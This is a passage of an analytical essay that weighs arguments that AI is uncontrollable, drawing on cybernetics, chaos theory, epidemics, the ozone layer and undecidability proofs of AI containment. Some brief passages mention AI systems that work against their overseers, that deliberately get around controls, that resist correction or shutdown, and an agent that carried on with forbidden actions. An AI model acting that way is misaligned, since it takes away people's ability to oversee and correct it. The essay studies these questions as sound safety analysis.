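Gershenson measures a system's complexity by multiplying how unpredictable it is by how regular it is. Pure noise has no regularity, so its complexity is zero, and even the simplest controller would be complex enough to handle it. Under Ashby's law, however, noise is the hardest case, since 64 equally likely disturbances carry 6 bits, the most that 64 disturbances can. Ashby's proof therefore does not apply to complexity measured this way, and the claim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls needs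 its own evidence.

Gershenson and his colleagues compared traffic lights that adjust themselves to the traffic with lights that follow a traditional, fixed method. The self-adjusting lights came close to the theoretical best at every density of traffic. They did least well at the few densities where their measured complexity was lower than that of the traffic. This supports the idea that controllers should adapt, and that a mismatch in complexity is associated with worse results. But the complexity measured was that of vehicles arriving at junctions, and the lights had no model of where the drivers were going or what they would do there. Gershenson counts only the part of the world that affects a system as its environment, so even his law would not require a controller to match the complexity of the whole living world.

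He adds, again following Bar-Yam, that complexity depends on scale, and that a controller must match its environment at several scales. A thousand traffic officers, each at their own junction, may cope with a thousand small jams, but they won't be able to evacuate the city unless they can act together. Counting the overseers of AI, or adding up their variety, could therefore overstate how well they would handle one large event.

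### "Near-infinite" taken literally

Some finite numbers are too big for any computer to work through, and in 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann estimated where they begin. People who doubt that anyone can control AI sometimes say that the living world has near-infinite complexity, though no finite number is close to infinity.

Bremermann argued that quantum physics limits how fast a given mass can process information. The limit, known as Bremermann's limit, is the mass's energy (mass times the speed of light squared) divided by Planck's constant, or roughly 10⁴⁷ bits per second for one gram. The usual calculation is for a computer with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, running for ten billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which is more than twice the Earth's actual age. By this limit, the computer could process at most a few times 10⁹² bits, which the calculation rounds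 up to 10⁹³.

A row of 310 on-off switches has 2³¹⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹³, which is more than the Earth-sized computer could list. Yet people use laptops for ordinary tasks such as writing letters, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has more than a hundred billion such switches in that memory alone. The exact value of the limit hardly matters, because every added switch doubles the number of states. If Bremermann's figure were a million times too low, the row would need only about 20 more switches to exceed the corrected limit.

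People can use a laptop without going through its states one by one. Ashby makes the same point with a search for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across a page. If the searcher could instead ask which half of the universe the atom is in, then which half of that half, and so on, the search would take just over four minutes at one question a second. Likewise, 310 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one state of the 310 switches.

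The fast method works only if the possibilities can be divided into usable groups. Ashby considers a machine with 50 inputs, each of which has 25 possible values. If every input affects every part of the machine, finding the right setting might take up to 25⁵⁰ trials, or about 10⁷⁰. If each input controls a separate part, and the person searching can see whether that part is working, 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials are enough. Ashby thought that most systems on Earth can be divided into separate parts like this. If they couldn't, he wrote, turning a page of his book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. In such a world regulation would be impossible and no organised life could persist.

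A controller can also be simpler when the same kinds of disturbance recur. Ashby describes a water bath with a thermostat, which in any minute may be disturbed by a cold draught, warm sunshine or a cold flask. Over a year with 400 such events, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁹¹, far more than Bremermann's Earth could process. The thermostat only has to make the right one of three responses each time.

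The number of states alone therefore cannot show that humanity is unable to control AI. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can use a laptop or keep a water bath warm. The claim about AI also requires an argument that the states of the living world cannot be grouped, separated or safely ignored.

The laptop is a favourable case because engineers designed its parts to affect one another only in planned ways, which nobody did for ecosystems or markets. AI could also connect things that used to be separate, since many organisations may come to rely on the same few models and share their mistakes. People's ability to control the outcomes they care about depends on whether the world contains enough separation and repetition, which the size of the numbers does not settle.

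### Less variety coming in, more going out

Controllers can also change either amount in the subtraction. Stafford Beer, who brought Ashby's law into management, wrote about attenuating (reducing) the variety a controller has to deal with and amplifying the controller's own. A shoe shop attenuates variety when it stocks a few dozen sizes instead of making a shoe for every foot. A company does the same when it limits an AI agent to refunds of up to £50, because it no longer has to foresee every way the agent could give away a large sum.

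Beer worked this out for whole organisations in his viable system model, presented in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). The model divides any organisation that can survive in changing surroundings into five parts. In a hospital, System 1 is the wards that treat patients. System 2 coordinates them, for instance with a timetable for the operating theatres. System 3 manages the hospital from day to day and audits its work, while System 4 monitors outside developments and plans for the future, perhaps for a new disease. System 5 sets policy and balances present needs against future ones. Each ward is also a viable system with the same five parts, so the nurses deal with most problems without involving the director.

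Attenuation can also remove the one thing the controller needs to know. Beer gives the example of a hospital patient with a fever, whom the staff must isolate at once. Nobody would find that patient by looking at the average temperature. His model therefore includes alarms, which he called algedonic, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. If performance in some part of the organisation departs too far from what it should be, and nobody there corrects it in time, the alarm goes to the next level up, and so on. Beer also required each channel between the parts to carry information faster than the sender produces it. An AI safety team that receives a thousand alerts a day but can read only fifty would not meet this requirement, however good the alerts were.

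Beer's viable system model is a plan for organisations. It shows how a director can run a hospital without matching the variety of everyone in it, but Beer's principles don't prove that an organisation built this way will cope with whatever happens to it.

Ashby illustrates amplification with twenty men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. Adjusting the controls in every room by hand might well be too much work for them, but if they become mechanics and look after 2,000 air conditioners, it may be easy. In another of his examples, a water bath needs a correction 100 times a day, which takes 36,500 choices between heating and cooling in a year, or 36,500 bits. If designing a thermostat to make those corrections takes 1,000 bits of choices, the designer's choices are amplified about 36 times over the year.

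This does not break the law of requisite variety. Ashby compared it to a crane, whose driver lifts a heavy load with a small movement of the hand because the engine supplies the rest of the energy. Similarly, each air conditioner gets information directly from the air in its room, not through a mechanic. A machine can therefore have a greater capacity for regulation than its builder. Ashby suggested that people might deal with the ills of society by building a regulator with much more than human capacity.

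His figure of one man-power for a dictator then looks like a limit on what one person can do directly. With ministers, police and informers, a dictator can control much more, as long as they do what he wants. The mechanics depend on their air conditioners in the same way, but an AI system that people use to amplify their oversight might work against them, which an air conditioner cannot do.

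## Whether life on Earth can be calculated, and whether control requires it

Premise 3 claims that no mind or machine can calculate life on Earth, and that nobody can control what nobody can calculate. The first claim is true if calculating means getting every detail right, but much less clearly true if it means forecasting the things people care about. The second is false as a general rule. Physicists can steady some systems they cannot forecast, and doctors eradicated smallpox without being able to forecast who would catch it next.

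### How small errors grow

One calculation starts with any number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats this step on each result. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, 0.5376, then about 0.9943 and 0.0225. The rule involves no chance, and anyone with a calculator can apply it.

If somebody knows the starting number only to within one ten-billionth, the error sometimes shrinks and sometimes grows, but on average it doubles at each step. Thirty-three doublings multiply it by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The error is then about 0.86, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is worthless from then on. Scientists call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules but magnifies small errors in this way.

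Even an instrument a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 steps, because the error doubles at each step and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million.

A chaotic system can be easy to calculate but hard to predict. If this map's starting number is sin²θ for some angle θ, the number after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so a mathematician can calculate step 1,000 without working through the first 999. But the formula multiplies any error in θ by 2ⁿ, so someone who knows θ only roughly can't use it to predict distant steps.

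Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. In the long run, the number is above 0.9 about 20% of the time for practically any starting point, so someone who has lost track of it can still give the odds. Similarly, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January ten years from now, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on 3 July.

### The weather after two weeks

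Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who made the "butterfly effect" famous, argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest movements of the air grow fastest and spread to larger ones, so each further reduction in those errors extends the forecast by less. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual limit of about two weeks for day-by-day forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early computer model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that even if forecasters cut today's starting errors tenfold, useful forecasts for the middle latitudes would reach only about 15 days.

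AI has since changed weather forecasting a great deal, although weather remains chaotic. An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and developers train it on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. By an earlier estimate, forecasting from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. That estimate was for a method that finds the most similar day in the past and predicts that the same weather will follow, whereas a neural network learns one general rule from all the days together.

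Although these models are accurate, they lack the butterfly effect. If someone changes the starting conditions slightly, their forecasts drift apart far more slowly than those of a physics-based model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar weakness in four recent models, which reproduced the later spread of errors to larger scales but were less able to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors.

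Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause in an artificial atmosphere, a set of equations with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale turbulence. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time steps behaved much like the true system, with something close to a butterfly effect. But it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than a network trained only on the slow variables at coarse time steps. They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time came closer to a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, perhaps partly because it takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error.

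Their explanation is that the coarse network learns the average effect of small eddies on large patterns without following the eddies themselves, whose errors would otherwise spread to the larger patterns. In Dyson's version of premise 3, any model smaller than the system itself leaves something out. The coarse network does leave out the individual eddies, but this made its forecast better.

AI weather models may fail in the cases that matter most. Several studies that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite found that AI models could not forecast extreme weather beyond anything in their training data, and the missing physics may be the reason. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* concludes that future models need better physical constraints. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are not sure that forecasters should want these constraints if they make everyday forecasts less accurate. Someone who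 worries mainly about rare disasters has more reason to want them.

The two-week limit is less certain than it was. Vonich and Hakim used hindsight to search for better starting conditions for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and repeated the process hundreds of times. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

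Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Some of the adjustments also compensated for errors in GraphCast itself, since the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%. Vonich and Hakim showed that a fairly coarse model can follow the real weather for about a month if it starts from the right conditions, but they leave open whether anyone can find those conditions in advance.

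Weather forecasters have long relied on ensembles rather than single forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and forecasters look at how far the results spread. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has helped collect ensembles from 13 forecasting centres for 20 years (ECMWF, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026).

ECMWF's newest experimental AI model gives odds up to six weeks ahead. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks, and much of the remaining skill comes from slow, large-scale patterns. The model matches the physics-based system from week 2 to week 6, and 45 of its runs predicted a sudden warming of the stratosphere 17 days before it happened on 10 November 2026. For Christmas week it predicted temperatures about 1°C above normal across most of Europe, which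 ECMWF calls a shift in likelihood, not a precise forecast. An energy company can use such a forecast to decide how much gas to store, but it is too imprecise to help a family plan a picnic.

### Computations without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a software company, describes a limit on prediction that, unlike chaos, applies even when the exact starting state is known. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is, in effect, to go through the same steps it does.

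The map with the formula is chaotic but not irreducible. Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is rule 30, which computes each row of black and white cells from the row before. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when both it and its right neighbour are white. The rule produces such an irregular pattern from a single black cell that Wolfram has used it to generate random numbers. The starting row is known exactly and the rule is short, but the obvious way to get row 1,000 is to work out the 999 rows before it.

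In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a pattern of this kind. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, then had it continue new patterns from their top halves. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right. A single small network is weak evidence about what AI can do, but Wolfram bases his case instead on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. This is the idea that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations, so no brain or machine can generally predict their behaviour faster than it unfolds. The principle is a hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but not that a rainforest or an economy is one of them.

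He concludes from this that if the behaviour of an AI or its surroundings is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that the AI will never do anything bad. The only systematic remedy is to build a system that does not use the full power of computation. But he also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict without running the whole process. For instance, the leftmost cell might always be black, however messy the rest becomes. He argues that technology depends on finding such pockets, just as people long ago discovered that a donkey could pull a cart despite the complex processes inside it.

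In his later preface to *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul*, the mathematician and novelist Rucker (2005) announces a proof that no simple trick can answer every question about natural processes. He then writes, "We live, in other words, amid splendor beyond our control." This step from the first half of premise 3 to the second needs its own argument, because people can control a donkey even though no simple trick answers every question about it.

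### The claim that life cannot be computed

Wolfram's irreducible systems are still computations, so a big enough computer could run them. Rubin and Crucifix argue in *Earth's Complexity Is Non-Computable* (2021) that no computer, however powerful, could simulate the Earth.

They take their argument from the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who wanted to know how an organism differs from a machine. In his model, a cell's enzymes, f, turn food, A, into products, B. The enzymes wear out, so the cell needs something to replace them, Φ. That wears out too, and its replacement has to come from the cell's own products. So f makes B, B makes Φ, and Φ makes f. A factory gets its machines from other factories, but Rosen's cell makes all of its own machinery. He argued that no computer can compute such a circle, because the definition of each part refers to a whole that already contains it.

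Rubin and Crucifix apply this to the planet. Living things produce most of the gases in the lower atmosphere, and those gases sustain living things. A climate model, by contrast, needs somebody outside it to write and correct its equations. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends Rosen's circle by letting the parts change form over time while the organism keeps maintaining itself.

The circularity alone does not prove much. Gatherer and Galpin (2013) review the objections in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*. Computer scientists can handle definitions that refer to themselves, and programmers routinely write functions that call themselves. Rosen also seems to have counted a function as computable only if the computer finishes for every input, which the standard definition does not require.

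Gatherer and Galpin then wrote a version of Rosen's system as a program. In some runs it settled into a steady state, with the parts replacing one another as fast as they broke down. With certain settings, whether it lived or died depended on chance. They do not say this refutes Rosen. His followers distinguish a simulation, which imitates what a system does, from a model, which also has the same causes in the same arrangement. They have dismissed earlier programs of this kind as mere simulations.

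That defence does not rule out the prediction that control requires. By Gatherer and Galpin's account, Rosen's school accepts that people can simulate living systems. A simulation may even predict them extremely well, although when it goes wrong, nobody may know why. A farmer who wants to save a harvest needs the prediction, whether or not the program works through the same causes as the wheat.

Simple programs can also reproduce some planetary self-regulation. In Daisyworld, an imaginary planet from the 1980s, dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while pale ones reflect it and cool them. As the sun brightens, pale daisies spread and keep the temperature fairly steady. *Resurrecting Gaia* reports later work in which ordinary competition between the daisies was enough to explain this stability, at least over some timescales. Rubin and Crucifix would answer that such feedback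 also occurs on lifeless planets, so it is not what makes the Earth alive.

They accept that scientists can reasonably try to predict large features, such as the start of the next ice age. In practice, they worry about geoengineering, such as dimming sunlight to cool the planet, because they think a living Earth would probably rearrange itself in response, in ways no ordinary climate model would reveal. This is a reason for caution about one very large intervention, but it doesn't follow that people can have no influence. Merlo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Beyond fatalism*, also treat the Earth as a single autonomous system and want people to learn how to move it towards states that favour life.

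The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that nobody can write equations for the future of the living world, or even give proper odds, because nobody can list everything that might happen in it. They point out that a screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and that nobody can list all its uses because the next one depends on the next situation. Evolution finds new uses too, as when feathers that had kept animals warm later helped them fly. The argument is persuasive for the next hundred million years of evolution but much weaker for next year. Some safeguards also work without a complete list of possibilities, just as a speed limit saves lives even though no official knows every reason why people will drive.

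Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies such arguments to AI. He argues that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are badly defined and information is scarce or misleading, while an algorithm has only a "small world" of data already defined for it. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion using the mathematics of complex systems. In such systems, new variables can appear at any time, no stable statistical pattern holds, and everything changes with context. Training data therefore never represent what comes next, so a machine that learns from them must eventually fail.

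### Predictions that have met the test

Rubin and Crucifix called protein folding one of the most concrete examples of the non-computable. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and they wrote that no computer could work out the right shape, even from the chain's full sequence. Four days before their paper appeared on 19 July 2021, *Nature* had published a description of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of many proteins from their sequences about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Within about a year, DeepMind had released predictions for some 200 million proteins. These results count against the claim that no computer could work out the shape, though one could still say that nobody has computed the folding process, since AlphaFold learned from shapes that experimenters had already found and does not imitate the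 folding itself.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a machine able to converse spontaneously over a longer period, as people do, was unreachable. ChatGPT came out a year later. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine, then judged which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character. Five minutes is short, but this is still a large advance on the chatbots of 2021, which according to Landgrebe and Smith could not smoothly book a hotel room.

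They also argued that nobody could adequately train a self-driving car for dense traffic in downtown San Francisco, where a flock of birds might cross the road just as a child runs after a ball. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service there to everyone in 2024. Its cars can get advice from remote staff and have had accidents, but they cope with the traffic.

All these predictions failed for much the same reason. The arguments behind them show, at most, that no model captures a complex system completely, and an incomplete model can still be useful.

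Jaeger's prediction that language models will never set their own goals still holds, because he counts any goal that traces back to a programmer, a user or the training data as imposed from outside. By that definition, an agent that chooses its own sub-goals and continues with forbidden actions, as Li, Feng and Sun observed, has no goals of its own, but it would be just as hard to oversee as if it did.

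Non-computability is also an awkward argument for people who think that AI is uncontrollable. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody has reason to fear superintelligence, and Jaeger calls it an unrealistic myth. If machines can never cope with the living world, then premise 7, in which self-sufficient machines take over that world, is doubtful. Machines might thrive without calculating the world, as bacteria do, but then people might also be able to control things without calculating them.

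### Steadying a chaotic system

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaos with small adjustments. Their method works on a relative of the earlier map, in which x becomes rx(1 − x) and r can be adjusted slightly. When r is 3.9, the map is chaotic, and the only number besides 0 that it leaves unchanged is 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436. This fixed point is unstable. Near this point, each step multiplies the deviation by 2 − r = −1.9, so a deviation of 0.001 becomes −0.0019, then 0.0036, and within about ten steps the number is moving all over its range again.

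Turning the dial by a small amount Δr changes the next value by about 0.7436 × (1 − 0.7436) × Δr, or 0.19066Δr. If the present deviation is d, then

next deviation ≈ −1.9d + 0.19066Δr

This is zero when Δr is 1.9 ÷ 0.19066, or about 9.97, times d. Suppose the number is 0.01 too high. The controller raises r by 0.0997 for one step, and the next deviation is about −0.0009 instead of −0.019. A second, much smaller adjustment leaves a deviation of about seven millionths.

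If the controller may change r by at most 0.1, this works only within about 0.01 of the fixed point. The controller therefore does nothing until the system comes that close. This typically happens within about a hundred steps, because a chaotic system keeps moving through its range.

The controller never forecasts more than one step ahead. It has to keep measuring the system, and it has to know where the fixed point is, how fast deviations grow near it and how the dial affects the system. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke pointed out that people can estimate these three things from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Within two years, experimenters had used this approach to steady a wobbling magnetic ribbon, and a variant of it to make a piece of rabbit heart beat more regularly. The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts helps with control, because small pushes can have large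 effects.

However, the method can hold a system only in a state or repeating cycle that the system could already follow on its own. Keeping x at 0.5 would require lowering r all the way to 2, which is far more than a nudge. Random jolts can also push x too far away for a nudge to work, and the controller must then wait for it to return. A system with many unstable directions requires more measurements and often more adjustable settings, and nobody has a way to adjust the world's weather like this. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that control does not always require long-range prediction, but their method does not make the living world controllable.

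### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Doctors who fight an epidemic also have to deal with something that multiplies. R₀ is the number of people whom one case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects only R₀(1 − v) others. The outbreak dies away once that number is below 1, which means that

v > 1 − 1/R₀

For smallpox, R₀ was around 5, so the threshold was about 80%. The formula doesn't require knowing who will infect whom, but it does assume that people mix evenly, which they don't.

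When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was infecting more than ten million people a year. In crowded regions, mass vaccination failed to stop outbreaks even where it had reached most people. The American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone in eastern Nigeria, so starting in late 1966 his team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This method, now called ring vaccination, could stop an outbreak with far fewer than 80% of the population immune because it protected the people the virus was most likely to reach next. Ring vaccination and surveillance, the search for new cases, became central to the campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

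Several features of smallpox made it easier to control. Most patients had an unmistakable rash and were not very infectious before it appeared. Vaccination often still worked in the first few days after exposure, and no animals carried the virus. The teams could therefore see nearly every failure of control in time to respond.

The ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, was harder to understand. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. But the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985 still came as a surprise, because the models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. In 1987, while researchers were still arguing about the cause of the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. They tightened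 it several times as the evidence improved, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

In 2018 researchers noticed that the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. Others traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the authorities there acted. This was the kind of control loop that Chin and colleagues require, and it worked on a planetary scale even though nobody can calculate the atmosphere in detail.

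### Well understood and poorly controlled

Climate change shows that understanding a system is not enough to control it. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius worked out roughly how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. In 1979, a committee led by Charney, in whose weather model errors had doubled every five days, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. Later research has mostly narrowed that range. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous changes to the climate, yet yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

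Antibiotic resistance is also well understood. An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria, and the resistant ones multiply in their place. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that taking too little of it would breed bacteria it could not kill. According to the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

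Ease of calculation doesn't explain why some of these efforts failed and others succeeded. Efforts to protect the ozone layer succeeded even though the ozone hole surprised experts, while efforts to limit warming failed even though the planet has warmed roughly as they expected. Slowness doesn't explain the difference either, since some of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer stay in the air for a century.

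The biggest difference is who bears the burden of the correction and who benefits. A smallpox vaccination protects the person who gets it. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the biggest could sell substitutes. But a country that gives up coal bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with the whole world, and a patient who goes without an unnecessary antibiotic mostly helps strangers. Coal, oil and gas are also part of nearly everything people do, so replacing them was never a matter of converting a few factories. Cheap solar power is now changing these incentives, and people need little persuasion to install it where it has become the cheapest option.

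Bacteria pose a second problem because they adapt. The smallpox virus never evolved a way around the vaccine, but every widely used antibiotic favours the bacteria that can survive it, so doctors have to keep finding new measures just to maintain the control they have. Adaptation cannot explain both failures, because the climate doesn't evolve resistance to policy. The four cases are also a small sample, chosen with hindsight.

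AI has features of both groups. A few companies make the most advanced chips, much as a few made CFCs. But whoever uses an AI system benefits at once, while other people bear much of the risk, as with coal and antibiotics. A system that learns may also find ways around attempts to control it, and unlike bacteria, it might do so deliberately.

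## Whether a program can be shown to be safe before it runs

Premise 4 is that no procedure can tell in advance whether a program is safe. This is true for programs in general, and follows from a theorem that the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. But the theorem is about a procedure that has to judge every possible program. People who want to run one particular program only need to know whether that one is safe, and sometimes they can find out before running it.

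### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt, or finish, while others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, but one that keeps adding 1 to a positive number until the result is negative never does. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

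Suppose somebody had written a program, H, that could correctly predict whether any program will eventually halt or run forever. A programmer could then write another program, M, that runs H on M's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that M will halt, M goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that M will run forever, M stops at once. H is wrong about M either way, so H cannot be right about every program. Computer scientists call this halting problem undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

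Running the program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but can never show that it won't. A program still running after a year might stop the next day. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle to find out whether it will ever boil.

He applies this to a gatekeeper who must decide whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. If the rule is never to open the safe, watching the programs run will eventually catch every one that breaks it, but no method can clear every program that obeys it. A duty, such as eventually answering every customer, is even harder to check. No method can confirm every program that fulfills it, because there is always another customer, or every program that fails, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

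In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, such as ever printing the letter X. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting. Safety is a property of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it.

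### A proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and published a revised version in a journal in 2021. They imagine a checker that takes any program and its input data and determines whether running the program would harm humans. A second program blocks whatever the checker finds harmful and allows everything else. Their proof that no such checker can exist has three steps.

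1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and otherwise does not.
3. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the verdict is "harmful", T halts, and if the verdict is "harmless", T runs forever. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

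The proof is correct, but it needs three assumptions. The first is that programs have unlimited memory. A program with fixed memory that never halts must eventually repeat an earlier state, which an observer could detect given enough time. The second is that the checker must handle every possible program, including those written to defeat it. The third is that the checker must always reach a verdict and never be wrong. The proof does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", and a gatekeeper can block whatever such a checker cannot clear. Some harmless programs will then never run, so Alfonseca and colleagues do not count this as containment, which they define as requiring the gatekeeper to allow every harmless program.

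The step Alfonseca and colleagues take from programs in general to superintelligence is weaker than their proof. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, that the state of the world could supply it with any input, and that harming humans is among its available instructions. If such a machine faithfully carried out every program it found in its input, including harmful instructions, whether it would harm humans would be undecidable even for that one machine. But a machine can work through a program without acting on it. They themselves quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, and such a man could work through HaltHarm on paper without hurting anybody.

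They also point out that people run billions of programs that have not been proven safe, and use their phones every day without starting a nuclear war. In practice, they write, approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but their theorem cannot settle that question.

### The wider case against complete control

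Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* describes a paradox about orders. Suppose someone tells an AI that obeys every command literally to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so nobody can have complete explicit control of it. This rules out a machine that follows every conceivable order. However, a butler could not follow that order either, and his employer would hardly lose control of the household if the butler asked what it meant.

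Yampolskiy analyses only what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that programmers can fully verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program, but he thinks people can at best make advanced AI safer, and he regards partial safety as worthless when humanity's existence is at stake. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it.

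Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She gives five constraints that put this out of reach:

- Incompleteness covers the "Disobey!" paradox and Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove.
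- Indeterminacy is the difficulty of writing morality down as rules, for instance for a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or injure its passengers.
- Incorrigibility is the danger that an AI will resist correction. Haider cites work by Nate Soares and colleagues on an AI built to be indifferent to shutdown, which would not spend even a little effort to make sure that people could still shut down its successors.
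- Unverifiability rests on Löb's theorem, by which a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acted only on proofs could not use its own system to prove that a more powerful successor would be reliable.
- Incomputability is the result of Alfonseca and colleagues.

Indeterminacy and incorrigibility are serious problems of ethics and design, but no theorem shows that they are insoluble. Löb's theorem also limits human mathematicians, who rely on their usual axioms even though they cannot prove from within those axioms that they are free of contradictions. Safety seldom requires full prediction. Nobody can foresee every move of a strong chess program, but a programmer can prove that it will never make an illegal one. Haider wants researchers to stop pursuing complete control, accept a small error rate and put their resources into detecting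 and correcting dangerous behaviour.

The boldest claim is that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, derives this from definitions. Rudnick defines a superintelligence as more intelligent than every human, and holds that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. So any system that humans limited would not be a superintelligence.

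The argument depends on the second of these statements, and Rudnick considers a good counterexample. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than the ants it infects, yet it makes them climb a plant and bite down on a leaf. He therefore restricts the statement to superintelligences, arguing that a human facing one would be like a human playing the best chess program, except that the game would involve the whole world. But unlike chess players, people who build a machine decide what resources their opponent starts with, and may be able to choose its goals.

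Rudnick replies that a goal people give an early AI might not last, since a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory, and that a superintelligence that agrees to limits could change its mind. He argues that only "significant" control counts, and that such control must last as long as the machine does. But showing that a goal might fail does not rule out a possible world in which it lasts, so Rudnick has shown at most that nobody could be sure of keeping control.

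### What mathematicians settle one case at a time

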